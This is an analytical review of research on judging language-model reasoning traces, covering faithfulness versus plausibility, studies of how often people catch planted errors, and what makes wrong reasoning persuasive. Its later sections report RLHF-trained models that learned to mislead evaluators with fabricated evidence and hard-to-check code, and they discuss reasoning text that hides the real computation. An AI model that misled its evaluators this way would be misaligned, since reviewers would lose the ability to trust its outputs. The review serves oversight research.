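# Judging AI reasoning steps: how far human judgement can be trusted, and standards that do not depend on it

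## What can be asked of a reasoning step

A large language model is a program that continues text. When asked a question, a current model often writes out some working before it gives an answer. This working is called the model's reasoning text, chain of thought or reasoning trace. Barez, Wu and colleagues give a typical case in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. A model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. It writes that all three sides are needed, cites Pythagoras's theorem, calculates 25 + 144 = 169, takes the square root to get a hypotenuse of 13 cm, and adds 5 + 12 + 13 to get 30 cm.

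When every line of a model's reasoning makes sense, people tend to trust the answer and to assume they have seen how the model reached it. The second assumption is common among researchers too. Barez and colleagues estimate that, of 1,000 recent papers that built on chain of thought, 244 also treated it as a way of interpreting the model. But a step can be correct mathematics and still give no information about how the model reached its answer.

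### How a model produces the text

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, one at a time. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, put the process in a single line:

S_{k+1} = S_k ⊕ M(S_k)

Here S_0 is the user's input, M is the model and ⊕ means "append". On each cycle the model reads the whole sequence so far and computes one token, which is added to the sequence for the next cycle. No other information carries over. Models do cache earlier intermediate results, but only to avoid recomputing what the tokens already determine. The paper compares this to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word to the board before each reset.

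Written reasoning steps matter because a model can do only a limited amount of computation in a single pass. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that one pass through a transformer, the standard design for these models, has a fixed depth, so the model cannot take more steps in sequence when a problem is harder. It can get around this limit by writing down partial results and reading them back.

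So the computation depends on the text, but the text may not explain the computation. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, where a fixed rule computes each number from all the earlier ones. A program that prints each number and reads the list back needs the 14 to compute the 42, yet the list does not show the rule. A second program could add 10 to every number it prints and subtract 10 whenever it reads, so that its output would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. It would work just as well but mislead anyone who took the printed numbers literally. The example shows only that such cases are possible, and whether real models use private codes of this kind is an empirical question.

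### Cutting the text into steps

Judging reasoning text piece by piece requires dividing it into steps, which are usually sentences or paragraphs. *TRACES* (2026), a paper on stopping models early once they have their answer, lists four ways to divide the text: by token or sentence, by paragraph, at special markers that the model inserts as it writes, and by asking a model to do the splitting. It finds no consensus, though paragraph breaks are the most common choice. When split at line breaks, the reasoning of one mid-sized DeepSeek model averaged 14 steps per problem on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 469 on problems from AIME, a hard school competition.

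The choice of unit affects results, so a claim that some percentage of steps is wrong or unused means little until one knows the unit. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) cut the same 100 reasoning texts both ways and got an average of 112 units per text by paragraph and 182 by sentence. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) notes that a blank line can fall in the middle of a piece of code or a long derivation. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), a preregistered reproduction of an earlier result, told models to put each step on its own line but split their output at blank lines, so a model that followed the instruction produced what counted as one long step. For one model, the study lost 185 of 1,319 problems because they yielded fewer than two steps.

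### Four properties that come apart

A step is plausible when it looks right to a reader. It is valid when it follows from the premises and earlier steps it rests on. It is useful when writing it raises the model's chance of reaching the correct answer. Researchers call the change a step makes to the probability of a chosen outcome the step's advantage. Reasoning text is faithful when it reflects the computation that produced the answer.

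Suppose a shop cuts a price by 10% and then raises it by 10%. The step "So the price returns to the start" sounds fine to many people, but it is invalid, since 100 falls to 90 and then rises only to 99. A valid step can also seem implausible, as many people find the claim that among 23 people a shared birthday is more likely than not. There are 253 pairs among 23 people, and if birthdays are spread evenly over 365 days, the chance that all of them differ is 365/365 × 364/365 × … × 343/365, or about 0.493, so the chance of a match is about 0.507.

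A step can also be valid without being true. If the triangle text had given the hypotenuse as 14 cm, the next line, 5 + 12 + 14 = 31, would follow correctly from a false premise, and the mistake would be in the earlier step.

A step can be valid without being useful to the model. "The two legs are 5 cm and 12 cm" is a valid restatement, but the model can read the same numbers in the question. *TRACES* finds that restatements cluster before the point where the model first has the correct answer. This suggests that they may help to set the problem up, but their position alone can't show that the model used them. *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests use more directly by altering the numbers in a step, with the earlier steps either intact or also altered, and measuring how much the model's confidence in its original answer changes. On MATH, a set of competition problems,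 over 30% of the steps from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% of those from Qwen3.6-35B had almost no effect. Some of these steps were correct self-checks. When the earlier numbers were altered and the check was left intact, the model still gave the wrong answer. The percentages depend on the threshold chosen, and altering numbers is probably a poor test of steps that contain few of them, but the self-checks show that a model can write a valid step and not use it.

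At the other extreme, some steps have no content to check. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, describe a model working out how far a man runs in a week. One sentence in the model's reasoning is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." It makes no claim about the problem, so it is neither valid nor invalid, but when the authors deleted only that sentence, a later step changed from "Each sprint is 60 meters" to one that began "So first, maybe I should find".

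It is less clear how much such words matter to the answer. Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, found that one model gave "Wait" an average probability of 26% after a paragraph break in texts that ended in a wrong answer, against 15% in texts that ended in a right one. They acknowledge that this is a correlation, and "Wait" may simply be a sign that the model is having difficulty. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, blocked words such as "So", "Hmm" and "Wait", which tend to appear where the model's internal state carries most information about the correct answer. Accuracy fell markedly, while blocking the same number of random tokens had little effect. Yet *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) penalised "wait", "hmm", "but" and similar words and found almost no loss of accuracy on 500 MATH problems, with answers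 about 1,000 tokens shorter. Evidently a "Hmm" can redirect the text without the answer depending on it. The results may differ partly because the first list includes words that carry an argument forward, such as "So" and "Therefore", while the second consists mostly of hesitations and changes of direction.

Reasoning text is legible when a given reader, human or model, can follow it, a property that is easy to confuse with those above. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores legibility from 0 to 4 and allows full marks for reasoning that is confused or goes down wrong paths, as long as the user can follow it. The reasoning must also be in the language of the original question, so a flawless proof in Chinese scores 0 for someone who asked in English. Five models averaged between 97% and almost 100% on this scale, on hard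 problems that they had answered correctly. These scores don't show whether the steps were valid or reflected what the models did.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

The most important distinction here, between plausibility and faithfulness, predates reasoning models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. They worried that researchers were measuring plausibility and reporting it as faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the model reached the prediction. They think this may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to doubt the explanation.

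Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing its faithfulness. People cannot tell by looking whether an explanation matches the model's process, and if they understood the process well enough to tell, they would not need the explanation. Showing that people make better decisions with an explanation does not show that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the content-word highlights and would do better at their task, although every highlight misreports what the model relied on.

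I think this argument succeeds against judging faithfulness by reading alone, which is how people usually judge it.

It does not rule out experiments in which people change the text and watch what the model does. Reasoning text also differs from the highlights Jacovi and Goldberg had in mind, because the model reads it back and so can depend on it. The Catalan numbers example shows that this dependence does not make the text a description. Jacovi and Goldberg also propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies and a determined critic can always find an input where it fails.

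Barez and colleagues use the word differently, calling reasoning text faithful only if it is both procedurally correct and an accurate reflection of the model's decision process. By that definition, text that accurately records a model's bad reasoning is unfaithful, though Jacovi and Goldberg would call it faithful. Their narrower sense is more convenient because it separates whether the reasoning is sound from whether the record of it is accurate. Nwadike and colleagues make the same distinction.

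Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, surveyed the field's many competing terms and sorted them into four criteria:

- Groundedness: the step agrees with the information in the question. A step that has the drummer Buddy Rich born in Chicago fails if the supplied document has him born in New York.
- Validity: the step contains no error of inference. If earlier steps give Einstein's birth as 1879 and his age at death as 76, "he died in 1965" is invalid.
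- Coherence: earlier steps supply what the step needs. "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if nothing has explained the 42.
- Utility: the step contributes to reaching the correct final answer.

Coherence depends on the reader more than the other criteria do. One group of annotators marked the step "A part of something is present in that something" as necessary, and another marked it unnecessary. Reasoning can also be useful without being valid. The survey reports that up to 51.8% of correct answers on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, came from invalid reasoning. The four criteria do not include faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. Lee and Hockenmaier note that many papers use the word to mean consistency with the question and earlier steps, which a reader can check without knowing anything about the model.

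### How human judgement became the default

A program can check a final answer against a key. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI saw no simple way to automate the checking of individual steps, so they used human labellers. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on steps from 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. They used it to train a process reward model, which scores each step and not only the final answer. When the model chose among many attempts at each problem in a 500-problem test set, it picked a correct one for 78% of the problems, more than either majority voting or a model trained on final answers alone.

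That was a strong practical result, but the labels mixed several questions. The instructions called a step neutral if it was appropriate in context, reasonable, correct, and contained only easily verified computations. A positive step also had to make progress towards the solution, and everything else was negative. "Correct" concerns validity, "progress" concerns usefulness, "reasonable" is close to plausibility, and ease of verification depends on the reader. Taken literally, the instructions make a correct step negative if it is hard to check. The main text of the paper describes neutral differently, as a label for ambiguous steps, such as poor but technically valid suggestions. Human approval was also part of the aim, and the authors counted it as a safety advantage that their method rewards "a human-endorsed chain-of-thought".

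Labellers had to agree with the researchers' own marks on at least 75% of 30 screening questions, so they could pass while still making the kind of error that audits of human step labels look for. Lightman and colleagues then used their large process reward model, trained on these labels, to label data for smaller models instead of collecting more human labels. Other developers skip human labels and score a step by how often the model goes on to reach the correct answer. Lee and Hockenmaier report that reward models trained this way are significantly worse at spotting invalid steps than models trained on validity labels, even when both start from the same model. Both kinds are called process reward models, so any score from one should be reported with what its training labels measured.

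An LLM judge, a language model prompted to assess another model's output, works from a written rubric and needs no step labels. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) uses a rubric that scores faithfulness, utility, coherence and factuality from 1 to 5. The scores still depend on human judgement, because people write the rubric and developers use examples to tune its wording. Emmons and colleagues, for instance, revised their judge's prompt until its scores matched the ones they expected on cases they had written by hand. Nwadike and colleagues prefer to test validity mechanically, by redoing the arithmetic or running a proof checker, and treat rubric scores as weaker evidence for cases where no such check exists.

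All of this relies on human readers, whose judgement needs testing in two ways. The first is whether the steps they approve are valid and the steps they reject are invalid, which requires a verdict on each step that does not depend on anyone's impression of it. The second is whether their judgement reflects what the model did to reach its answer, which requires experiments on the model. Agreement between annotators settles neither question, because people can share a mistake. A mathematician might catch every invalid line in a solution to the triangle problem and still not know whether the model had reached the answer of 30 cm before it wrote the first line.

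## How often readers notice errors in reasoning text

To test whether people can tell valid reasoning steps from invalid ones, researchers need texts with known errors. They usually insert a mistake into some copies of a sound piece of reasoning and ask readers whether anything is wrong. The unaltered copies are equally necessary, because a reader who objects to everything would catch every mistake in the altered ones.

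### Planted errors in moral reasoning

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this kind with 800 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw one case, made up of a picture with a short description of a social situation, a model's reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. They then answered "Does the reasoning contain a factual or logical error?" and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system to make similar judgements.

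GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, wrote the original reasoning, and two annotators checked all of it. The researchers left some texts unchanged and put one of three kinds of error into each of the others. To see how the errors differ, take an invented example in which a picture shows a man cutting the lock off a bicycle, and the description says that the bicycle is his neighbour's. Sound reasoning might be: "The man is cutting the lock. The bicycle belongs to his neighbour, and nothing suggests that the neighbour agreed to this. Taking someone's property without their agreement is wrong, so the act is unacceptable."

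An omission deletes a step that the verdict depends on, such as the neighbour's agreement, and hides the gap. A contradiction reverses a step, so that the bicycle is first the neighbour's and later the man's own. A hallucination adds a detail that is in neither the picture nor the description, such as a child crying beside the bicycle. Annotators checked a sample of 120 altered texts and found the intended error in 95.8% of them.

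The cases came from a benchmark that labels each behaviour acceptable or unacceptable. Half of the texts concluded with the verdict that matched the label, and half with the opposite verdict. The table shows the share of workers who reported an error.

| Reasoning text | All verdicts | Verdict matched the label | Verdict opposed the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
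| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

### What a reader's objection is worth

The hit rate is the share of flawed texts in which readers report an error, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound texts in which they do. Neither rate is very informative alone, since a reader can raise the hit rate by objecting more often.

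Psychologists combine the two rates in a measure called d-prime, which comes from signal detection theory. The theory assumes that every text gives the reader some impression of wrongness, that these impressions vary along a normal curve, and that the reader objects when the impression passes a threshold. The d-prime is the distance between the average impression from flawed texts and the average from sound ones, in standard deviations:

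d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For omissions, z(0.394) is −0.27 and z(0.155) is −1.02, so d′ is about 0.75. It is about 1.5 for contradictions and 1.4 for hallucinations. A d′ of zero would mean that readers could not tell flawed texts from sound ones. Readers asked to pick the flawed text from a pair would be right about 70% of the time with a d′ of 0.75, and about 86% with a d′ of 1.5. Each worker judged only one text, so these figures describe the group, not individual readers.

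If 200 of 1,000 texts contain an omission and the other 800 contain no error, then at the rates above readers will object to about 79 of the 200 and 124 of the 800. Of these 203 objections, 79 (39%) concern a text with a real omission. Readers will pass the other 797 texts, of which 121 (15%) contain an omission. A reader's approval therefore lowers the chance of an omission only from 20% to about 15%. Approval from a second, independent reader would lower it to about 11%, but real readers may well overlook the same omissions, in which case the second approval would lower it by less. Readers notice contradictions more often, so if the 200 texts contained contradictions instead, an objection would raise the chance of an error from 20% to 53%, and approval would lower it to 8%.

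The 20% is an assumption, and the true figure is uncertain. Park and colleagues report omissions in roughly 56–68% of texts from six models. But when they ran one of those models, GPT-5.2, on a smaller set of cases, they found errors of any kind in only 23% of its texts. If 60% of texts had omissions, a text that a reader had approved would still be slightly more likely than not to contain an omission.

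### Agreement, trust and tone

Many of the false alarms seem to have come from people who disliked the conclusion. When the reasoning was sound, 4% of workers reported an error if the verdict matched the label, compared with 27% if it didn't. Some of the reports in the second group may not have been false alarms, because someone who is sure a verdict is wrong has good reason to think the argument for it fails somewhere, even if no single step stands out.

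Readers also objected to flawed texts more often, by 17 to 27 percentage points, when the verdict opposed the label. So an objection is more informative when it comes with a verdict that most readers accept. If 20% of texts have an omission, an objection raises the probability of an omission to about 66% when the verdict matches the label, but only to about 31% when it does not. Approval lowers it to about 15% in both cases. The 66% is rough because the 4% false-alarm rate behind it represents only about four people, if the groups were equal in size.

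Workers' ratings are consistent with this pattern. Agreement with the verdict had a correlation of 0.82 with trust in the system, on a scale from −1 to 1. Reporting an error was negatively correlated with both agreement (−0.29) and trust (−0.45). Workers answered the question about errors first, so finding an error may have lowered their agreement. The correlations therefore don't show that agreement makes people careless, and Park and colleagues don't claim that they do.

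Workers who missed a planted error gave average ratings of 4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust, close to the 4.21 and 3.23 for sound texts. Those who noticed the error gave averages of 3.30 and 1.99. In 27.5% of the omission cases, the worker missed the error and rated agreement or trust at 5 or more, about twice the rate for the other two kinds of error. An appendix to the paper gives 42% and 35% for omissions under the two kinds of verdict, which cannot average to 27.5%, but omissions have the highest rate in both sets of figures.

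Park and colleagues also varied how confident the text sounded, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in the hedged version and "definitely" and "obvious" in the confident one. Workers reported errors in 50.4% of hedged texts, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones, while their agreement and trust hardly changed. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone makes readers check less carefully, and they found the strongest effect for omissions.

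I would read this result more cautiously.

The averages appear to include the sound texts, because the average for flawed texts alone would be about 58%. A confident tone may therefore have made people less willing to object to any text, sound or flawed, which would reduce false alarms as well as correctly noticed errors.

### Why omissions are hard to see

Readers can spot a contradiction or an invented detail by checking what the text says. In the bicycle example, they can compare the two statements about the owner, or look for the crying child in the picture. To notice a missing step, they have to work out what the verdict requires and then check whether the text includes it, which means partly rebuilding the argument.

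Readers also fill gaps without noticing. Most people who see a man cutting a lock off his neighbour's bicycle will assume that the neighbour did not agree to it, so an argument that leaves out this step will seem complete to them, even though the step is the one most open to challenge. The neighbour might have lost the key and asked for help, and then the argument's verdict would be wrong.

Everyday arguments, which logicians call enthymemes when they leave out premises, often do so. Park and colleagues suggest that some workers may have considered the missing steps too obvious to mention. If so, some of the misses were reasonable. Whether a gap counts as an error depends on what the reader can be expected to supply, and the annotators in Lee and Hockenmaier's survey disagreed about this kind of judgement.

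The wording of the question may also have lowered the figure. A worker who noticed a missing step could fairly answer that the text contained no "factual or logical error". When Park and colleagues asked a language model a similarly general question, it reported 31% of the omissions. When they gave it definitions of the three errors, it reported 79%, with no increase in false alarms. They did not try giving people the definitions, so it is unclear how much of the low hit rate for omissions was due to readers not noticing them and how much to how readers interpreted the question.

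### Checking short solutions in different formats

The answer to an arithmetic problem is less open to dispute than a moral verdict. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, asked 50 university students to check answers that GPT-5 had written to grade-school mathematics problems, logic puzzles and questions that require facts from several documents. They compared six formats:

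- a direct answer
- plain step-by-step reasoning
- several separate solutions with a majority vote
- a plan followed by its execution
- a series of subproblems
- a general template applied to the problem

All the original texts reached the correct answer. The researchers then put a wrong calculation or a false premise into some of them.

Across the six formats, students flagged 163 of 173 flawed texts (94%) and 32 of 227 sound ones (14%), counting "I cannot determine" as a flag. This gives a d′ above 2.5, far better than in the moral cases. Students probably did better because the problems were fairly easy, the texts averaged about four steps, and none of the planted errors was an omission. It probably also helped that each student saw the same problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without, and could notice when a number differed between texts.

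Lim and colleagues mainly found that the formats people prefer differ from those that help them most. Asked which format was most helpful overall, 13 students chose the plan, and 11 each chose plain steps and subproblems. Students noticed that something was wrong in 92% to 96% of flawed texts, depending on the format. The format made more difference to whether they could locate the error. When students named a step in a flawed text, they chose the right one in 21 of 22 cases with plain steps, but in only 12 of 21 with the plan and 12 of 23 with the template. The gap between plain steps and the plan would be unlikely to arise by chance (Fisher exact test, p ≈ 0.004).

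The evidence on false alarms is weaker. Students wrongly reported errors in 5 of 24 sound texts (20.8%) in the subproblem format, against 2 of 26 (7.7%) with plain steps. Lim and colleagues stress this difference, but one of that size would often arise by chance (p ≈ 0.24). Students' opinion of the subproblem format was also better founded than Lim and colleagues imply. The most students voted it the format that made errors easiest to locate, and it ranked second for locating errors, with 19 of 21.

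When students located an error, they identified its type correctly in only 43 of 109 cases. On a separate problem, they agreed only weakly about which step was most important to the answer. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was between 0.11 and 0.37 depending on the format.

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger benefit from changing how the reasoning is presented. In the study, 125 undergraduates checked solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, each with four to seven steps. Students who read plain text gave the right verdict 73.5% of the time and identified the faulty step 66.1% of the time. With an interactive diagram that linked each quantity to the ones it came from, the figures were 85.6% and 85.2%.

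These verdict scores need careful interpretation because nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong. A student who called every solution wrong without reading any would have scored 90%, more than any group averaged. The diagram may simply have made students readier to object. The improvement in finding the faulty step is better evidence that the diagram helped, because objecting more often would not help students find it. Undergraduates reading plain text often failed to find a mistake even in mathematics meant for children. Unlike the students in the six-format study, they saw each problem only once and had no second version to compare it with.

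### When readers have to answer the question themselves

In all these studies, researchers had asked people to look for errors. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) examined a more ordinary situation, in which people consult a model while answering a question. The researchers gave 559 participants ten problems in the style of the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and chose problems that their models got right only half the time. Someone who copied every answer would score 5 out of 10, and someone who recognised bad reasoning could do better.

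One group saw only the model's answer and scored 6.18 on average. A second group saw a summary of the reasoning with the answer and scored 6.11. A third group had to read the full reasoning before clicking to reveal the answer and scored 5.46.

The comparison between the first two groups is the easiest to interpret, because both used GPT-5. The summary made no detectable difference to accuracy, but it raised average trust from 3.61 to 3.83 on a five-point scale. The third group's lower score is harder to interpret. GPT-5's full reasoning is not available, so Fernandes and colleagues used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, for that group. They checked that the two models did equally well on the chosen problems, but the models may still differ in style and in how convincing their mistakes are. The groups also differed in whether participants had to click for the answer.

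Participants were poor judges of how well they had done. All three groups estimated their scores at about 8 out of 10, even though the researchers had promised extra pay for an accurate estimate. Those who saw reasoning rated their confidence in the model's answers at about 77 out of 100, although half of those answers were wrong. Their confidence in their own answers was also a weak guide to which ones were correct. When a correct and an incorrect answer from the same person were compared at random, the person had been more confident in the correct one only 56–59% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

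The scores do not separate rejections of the model's wrong answers from rejections of its right ones. A participant who made one of each could get the same score as someone who copied everything. The study also had no group working without a model, so it cannot show how much of the improvement over 5 came from reading critically and how much from participants solving problems themselves.

Participants' own descriptions suggest that many did not try to check the reasoning. In the full-reasoning group, 35.3% said they had relied mainly on the model for answers, and only 20.8% described working out an answer before comparing it with the model's. In the summary group, the figures were 27.5% and 28.6%.

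### How far the results carry

Crowd workers have little reason to care whether a model's moral verdict is sound, and the median worker in the moral study spent 6.8 minutes on the whole task. Someone with more at stake might read more closely. But an explicit question about errors prompts people to look for them, and most chatbot users never get that prompt. These biases work in opposite directions, and none of the studies measures either.

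Artificial errors are probably easier to find than natural ones. A planted contradiction clashes with the text around it, but when a model makes its own mistake early, the later steps may follow from it consistently, as when a wrong hypotenuse of 14 cm leads to a perimeter of 31 cm. Natural texts can also contain several errors at once, or errors too slight to fit any of the categories. Artificial omissions, however, could be harder to notice than natural ones, since some of the deleted steps may have been unnecessary for any reasonable reader.

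The texts were also very short by the standards of current models. Students in the two mathematics studies read a handful of steps, whereas the DeepSeek model mentioned earlier averaged 469 steps on hard competition problems. Length itself affects readers, so these results may not hold for texts a hundred times longer.

Moral verdicts are open to dispute, but workers mostly shared the labellers' views. For sound texts, their average agreement was 5.86 out of 7 when the verdict matched the benchmark's label and 2.54 when it did not. The labels could still be wrong, but the results do not depend on labels that readers found arbitrary.

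Readers who are looking for mistakes can catch most contradictions, false premises and wrong calculations in a text of a few steps, at least when they could solve the problem themselves. They are much less likely to report a missing step, so their approval is weak evidence that nothing is missing. On the LSAT problems, which were hard for both the participants and the models, a summary of the reasoning made people trust the model more but did not improve their answers.

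## What makes wrong reasoning convincing

People find a wrong answer more believable when a model argues for it, even on everyday questions that need no expertise. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Arguments that Alter Minds* with 100 questions from two benchmarks, one about social situations and one about general common sense. One question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. For each question, the researchers had GPT-4o write one short argument for and one against the benchmark's correct answer (here "bedroom"), and do the same for a wrong answer. The argument for "bedroom" is that bedrooms are private and quiet, and the one against is that many people share theirs. Neither argument adds information about the person in the question.

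Online raters read the argument for an answer, the argument against it, or both, and then scored the answer's plausibility from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Palta and colleagues compared these 3,000 ratings with 1,000 from an earlier study in which raters saw no arguments.

| Arguments shown | Social, correct answer | Social, wrong answer | General, correct answer | General, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
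| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| For | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Against | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

Without arguments, correct answers scored 1.8 to 1.9 points above wrong ones. When each answer came with an argument in its favour, the difference fell to about 1 point. On the social questions, wrong answers with an argument for them scored slightly higher than correct answers with an argument against them.

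Supporting arguments lowered the ratings of correct answers. Palta and colleagues suggest that readers start to doubt something obvious when a model argues for it. But different people rated the answers shown without arguments, so some of the drop may come from differences between the groups.

Seventeen language models gave another 13,600 ratings. Supporting arguments raised their ratings of wrong answers by 0.8 to 1.0 points, about twice the effect on people, so replacing human readers with an LLM judge would not remove the problem.

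### Certainty, length and the number of claims

A sentence expressing certainty or doubt can affect whether readers accept a model's answer as much as an error in the reasoning does. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave 68 people six factual questions each, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast, along with a model's answer and reasoning. Half of the reasoning texts contained a flaw. Each text ended with a sentence expressing certainty, a sentence expressing doubt, or neither. People accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. They accepted 96% of answers when the text expressed certainty, 91% when it expressed neither, and 84% when it expressed doubt.

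A reader who already knew the answer could reasonably accept it despite flawed reasoning. The flawed text about Miami, for example, puts the city in California, then places it on the Atlantic and correctly concludes that it is not on the West Coast. The effect of certainty is easier to interpret, because the added sentence had no bearing on the question. Park and colleagues found almost no change in trust when they varied only the tone of the wording, so an explicit statement may matter more than tone. Sun and colleagues also varied whether the reasoning appeared at once, after a delay or at the click of a button. This made no significant difference, but with only 22 or 23 people in each group, they could have missed a modest one.

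The evidence on length is much weaker. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people to judge 15 GPT-5 answers to critical-thinking questions. The answers were between 42 and 150 words long, and the researchers had made seven of them wrong by changing only the conclusion. They estimated that people rejected 54% of the wrong answers of medium length, but only 25% of the short ones and 31% of the long ones.

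Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium length may be a "sweet spot". But the study had only seven wrong answers across three lengths, an average of two or three per length, and each question appeared at only one length. The errors in the medium answers may simply have been easier to spot. The 95% confidence intervals for short and medium answers (13–42% and 36–71%) also overlap, so we can't tell from this study whether length matters. The study provides slightly better evidence that readers defer to a stated conclusion, since they accepted about six in ten wrong answers whose own steps pointed the other way, but this evidence also comes from only seven questions.

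There is far more evidence about how the number of factual claims affects persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults took part in experiments in which models tried to change people's minds on political issues. Models told to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

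The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more or less persuasive. Telling models to emphasise facts also made some of them less accurate. With that instruction, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Conversations in the experiments lasted about nine minutes on average, so people had little chance to check the claims. The experiments were about political opinions rather than solutions to problems, so the figures may not carry over to reasoning text.

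### Training a model on approval

A model trained to please readers may learn to use features like these if readers respond to them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs and developers train a reward model to predict the ratings. They then train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied the effect on two small models, now several generations old. One answered two-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct, and could consult the passage. The other model wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. Ten students had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct, and could run their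 own tests.

For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried one reward model based on general chatbot preferences and another based on people's judgements of arguments. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, imitating how the students had checked programs in a pilot. The table shows the results after training, and its last column covers problems that the model got wrong both before and after.

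| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely improved. When the reward was based on judgements of arguments, evaluators ended up less accurate than chance.

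The trained question-answering model's made-up evidence, which included statistics, was more convincing than the original model's. Its arguments also supported one answer throughout, whereas the original's sometimes started out supporting one option and ended up supporting the other. The trained programming model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so students relied on running tests instead of reading the code. One of these programs passed every test its evaluator wrote, but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its error was easier to find.

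### How reliability can fall while approval rises

Training changed the outputs that the evaluators in this experiment were judging, but it did not make the evaluators lazier. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540 before).

Suppose half of a model's outputs are correct, and reviewers pass 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 outputs, they pass 45 correct and 15 wrong, so 75% of the passed outputs are correct. If training raises the pass rate of wrong outputs to 60% and changes nothing else, reviewers pass 45 correct and 30 wrong, and the share of passed outputs that are correct falls to 60%. Overall approval rises from 60% to 75%, so a developer who tracks only approval will see an improvement.

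The pass rate of wrong outputs can double like this without any reviewer becoming less careful, if a larger share of the errors are hard to spot. Suppose reviewers pass 10% of clumsy errors and 90% of polished ones, both before and after training. If training raises the polished share of errors from a quarter to five-eighths, the pass rate of wrong outputs rises from 30% to 60%.

The model's accuracy may of course improve as well. The relation is simplest in odds, meaning the number of correct outputs for each wrong one:

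odds among passed outputs = odds among all outputs × (pass rate of correct outputs ÷ pass rate of wrong outputs)

Before training, the odds that a passed output is correct are 1 × (0.9 ÷ 0.3) = 3, so 75% of the outputs that reviewers pass are correct. After training, the odds are 1 × (0.9 ÷ 0.6) = 1.5, or 60%. To restore the original 75%, the model would have to get two-thirds of its outputs right instead of half. Even then, reviewers would pass 20 wrong outputs of every 100 they review instead of 15, because they would be passing more outputs.

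### When approval training improves the answers

Training a model on reviewers' approval often improves its accuracy. Reviewers in the example pass correct answers three times as often as wrong ones, so a model gains approval by being right more often. But they pass polished errors as often as correct answers, so training will tend to produce whichever is easier for the model to learn.

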